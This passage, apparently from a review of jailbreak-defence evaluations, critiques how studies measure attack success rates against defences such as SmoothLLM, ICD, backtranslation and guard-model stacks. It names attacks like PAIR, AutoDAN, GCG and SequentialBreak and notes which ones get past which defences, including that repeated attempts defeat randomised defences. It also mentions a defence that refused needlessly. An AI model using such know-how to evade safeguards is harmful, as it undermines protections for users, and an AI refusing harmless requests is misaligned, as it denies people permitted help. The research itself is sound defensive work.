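| Judge | Accuracy, undefended | Kappa, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Kappa, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
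| HarmBench | 82.0% | 0.64 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 81.4% | 0.64 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 71.4% | 0.38 | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 0.34 | 78.7% | 0.57 |

The sampling may explain why judges seem more reliable on defended models here. Luo and Han chose four of the ten experiments because the automated labels looked questionable. The published accuracies are consistent with 350 answers from undefended models and 150 from defended ones, which would put all four of these harder experiments in the undefended group.

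A judge with 90% accuracy is not accurate enough to measure a strong defence. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, and a defence cuts the true ASR from 50% to 5%. The measured ASR would fall only from 50% to 14%, because most of the answers counted as jailbreaks in the defended model would be harmless ones the judge misclassified. The judge's errors affect the measured ASR more as the true ASR falls.

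### What the model would have refused anyway

In Goren and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN never succeeded on undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its success rate was also 0% with every defence. This is strange, because Goren and colleagues describe the AutoDAN prompts as having bypassed that model's safeguards, and AutoDAN succeeded 76% of the time on the same model in Mia and colleagues' study.

Goren and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which combines a prompt template with a random search for a suffix. AlignTree reduced its success rate to 0% on all three models, while SmoothLLM blocked nothing. But the test used only 39 prompts, and without a defence the attack succeeded on just five of them for Llama and four for each of the other two models, so the claim of "exceptional performance" rests on 13 jailbreaks. Luo and Han took a ready-made template and suffix from the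 same attack, and about 85% of single attempts succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 13% in Goren and colleagues' test. Searching for a new suffix for each prompt, as Goren and colleagues did, should have made the attack stronger, so either they set it up poorly or the two studies' judges applied very different standards.

These cases are a good argument for reporting the gain over the undefended model instead of the defended ASR alone. Luo and Han use the relative reduction,

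(undefended ASR − defended ASR) / undefended ASR,

and average it over the attacks. A defended rate of 2% then counts as a large gain if the undefended rate was 90%, and as no gain if it was already 2%.

Averaging the relative reductions across attacks gives every attack equal weight, even one that hardly ever works. On GPT-5.4-mini, five attacks on 200 requests produced 281 successes without a defence. One combination of guard models reduced this to 3 and another to 44, yet their average reductions were 92.3% and 90.4%. The first combination's average was so low mainly because of DSN, a suffix attack that had succeeded only four times without a defence, so a single remaining success took five points off the average. Anyone reporting relative reductions should therefore give the counts too.

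Testing weaker models avoids tiny counts of successful attacks and so gives a clearer measurement, but most operators want to know about stronger models. Luo and Han measured most of their ASR reductions on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 because attacks on the leading closed models had almost never worked in their pilot runs. On Claude Sonnet 4, requests with GCG suffixes succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 5% for the same requests asked plainly.

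### Who runs the baselines

SmoothLLM and ICD appear mostly in papers that propose another method. Researchers can favour their own method without being dishonest, because they know it better and will fix its problems as they find them. Goren and colleagues chose AlignTree's blocking threshold separately for each model but used the same SmoothLLM settings on all of them. They also trained AlignTree partly on PAIR and AutoDAN prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, though they didn't reuse any. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold for backtranslation using PAIR and MT-Bench, which also appear in their main results. This probably gave them only a small advantage, because the stricter setting they rejected still stopped 90% of PAIR's attempts, compared with 94% for the one they chose.

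Each group adjusted one baseline. AutoDefense, which has several models discuss whether a request is harmful, kept refusing unnecessarily, so Goren and colleagues rewrote its prompts. Wang and colleagues changed the threshold of a method that asks the model to rate its own answers.

Authors also decide which results are prominent. Wang and colleagues put ICD in an appendix because they considered it a different type of defence that could be combined with their own, backtranslation. ICD did better than backtranslation in three of the 13 comparisons, all on GPT-3.5, and worse in eight. On GPT-3.5, it stopped 90% of PAP attempts, while backtranslation stopped 70%. On Llama 2, it stopped 19% of AutoDAN attempts, while the undefended model resisted 40%.

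Unequal attacks are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues let PAIR attack every defended system directly, which is more than many papers do. The share of attempts stopped on Vicuna changed as follows:

| Defence | PAIR written against undefended model | PAIR attacking the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 76% | 2% |
| Paraphrase | 80% | 4% |
| ICD | 70% | 12% |
| Backtranslation | 94% | 56% |

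Unlike PAIR, GCG and AutoDAN generated their prompts by attacking only undefended models, because both need token probabilities that a multi-stage system doesn't supply. So Backtranslation's 96% success rate against AutoDAN on Vicuna can't be compared with its 56% against PAIR.

PAIR could also try up to 60 prompts for each request. A randomised defence gives the attacker a new chance with each prompt. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 60 would succeed about 95% of the time. The number of attempts may therefore explain part of the disagreement over SmoothLLM described at the start of this section.

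Researchers who don't tune the baselines can argue that people deploy default settings. Few operators have a collection of attacks to tune against, and a defence that needs careful adjustment is less useful than one that works straight away. This argument is fair if the baseline really uses its default settings and the new method also has to use one setting everywhere. Three copies for SmoothLLM and ten examples for ICD are not the settings their inventors mainly used. SmoothLLM's original headline results also came from the best of many settings, so even a correct default run will usually look worse than they do.

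### Whether the defences are rivals

An operator could use an input check, ICD and SmoothLLM together, so a table that ranks them may be answering the wrong question.

Luo and Han tested combinations of defences in four steps:

1. They ran 19 attacks on six models and picked five that worked well: a template with a suffix, DSN, an instruction not to refuse, SequentialBreak (which hides the request in a series of questions or a game) and ReNeLLM.
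2. They measured how 15 defences, alone and combined, changed AlpacaEval win rates on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Only the best few in each group went forward.
3. They ran the five attacks against these defences on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, allowing as many attempts as in the first step.
4. They combined the best defences from different stages and repeated the tests.

HarmBench judged the answers to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The changes in ASR and win rate below are relative, and the last column gives the size of any extra models:

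| Defence | ASR reduction | Win-rate change | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD, ten examples | 12.1% | −1.5% | none |
| Self-Reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% | 7 billion |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% | 0.09 billion |
| WildGuard on prompts | 79.9% | −9.6% | 7 billion |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion |
| Two guards on prompts, two on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion |
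| Two guards on prompts, Self-Reminder, three on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion |

Combinations of defences beat the best single defence, WildGuard. The system with four guards blocked more attacks than WildGuard and lowered the win rate less, while adding about half a second per answer. But its guards have five times as many parameters as Vicuna-7B, one of the models they were protecting. The largest system added 2.2 seconds. Adding the small Prompt Guard 2 to WildGuard also improves on WildGuard alone and takes much less computation than the larger systems, with no further loss of win rate and no measurable delay.

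The two prompt guards alone left about 18% of the original attack success rate (ASR), and the two answer guards alone left about 16%. All four together would leave about 3% if they missed attacks independently, but they left 5.4%, mostly because of SequentialBreak. The order of prompt defences also mattered. ICD followed by Self-Reminder reduced ASR by 30.5%, compared with 21.9% in the reverse order, but it also lowered the win rate more (13.9% against 9.7%).

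The results are less informative about the three baselines. The perplexity filter stopped nearly all DSN attempts but had no real effect on the other four attacks. SmoothLLM is missing from the attack tests, which included only the four input-changing defences with the best win rates. The weakest of these had lost 16.3%, so SmoothLLM presumably lost more. The study also didn't test a combination of an input check, ICD and SmoothLLM against attacks, and good results from several guard models don't imply that those three would work well together.

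Luo and Han then tested their recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 mostly new harmful requests. The largest system cut the attack success rate by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the small pair of prompt guards cut it by 90.4% and 84.8%. These results on newer models are encouraging, but the attacks were not optimised against the guards.

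The helpfulness results are harder to interpret because the two tests would lead an operator to choose different systems. On Gemini, the small pair refused only 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.1%. If blocked answers always lose, the pair must have blocked about one in ten of AlpacaEval's everyday instructions. The largest system refused 8% of XSTest's safe prompts but lowered the win rate by only 0.5%.

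### What a fair comparison should report

At a minimum, a paper that uses these defences as baselines should give:

- the exact settings, including SmoothLLM's number of copies, alteration rate, voting rule and returned answer, the number and wording of ICD's examples, and the input check's model and threshold
- the undefended model's result for every attack, with the number of successes as well as the percentage
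- the number of attempts allowed per request, and whether one success is enough
- the judge and its threshold, with human labels for a sample of answers from each defence
- whether the attacker worked against the undefended model or the defended system, with the same allowance of attempts for every defence
- both the refusal rate and the quality of answers on harmless prompts
- what the authors tuned, on which data, for the baselines as well as for their own method
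- the extra time and computing power per prompt.

Most of this is easy to report, because researchers already have the information. Labelling answers by hand and attacking each defended system take more work, but even 50 labelled answers per defence would show whether the judge is counting confused answers as compliance.
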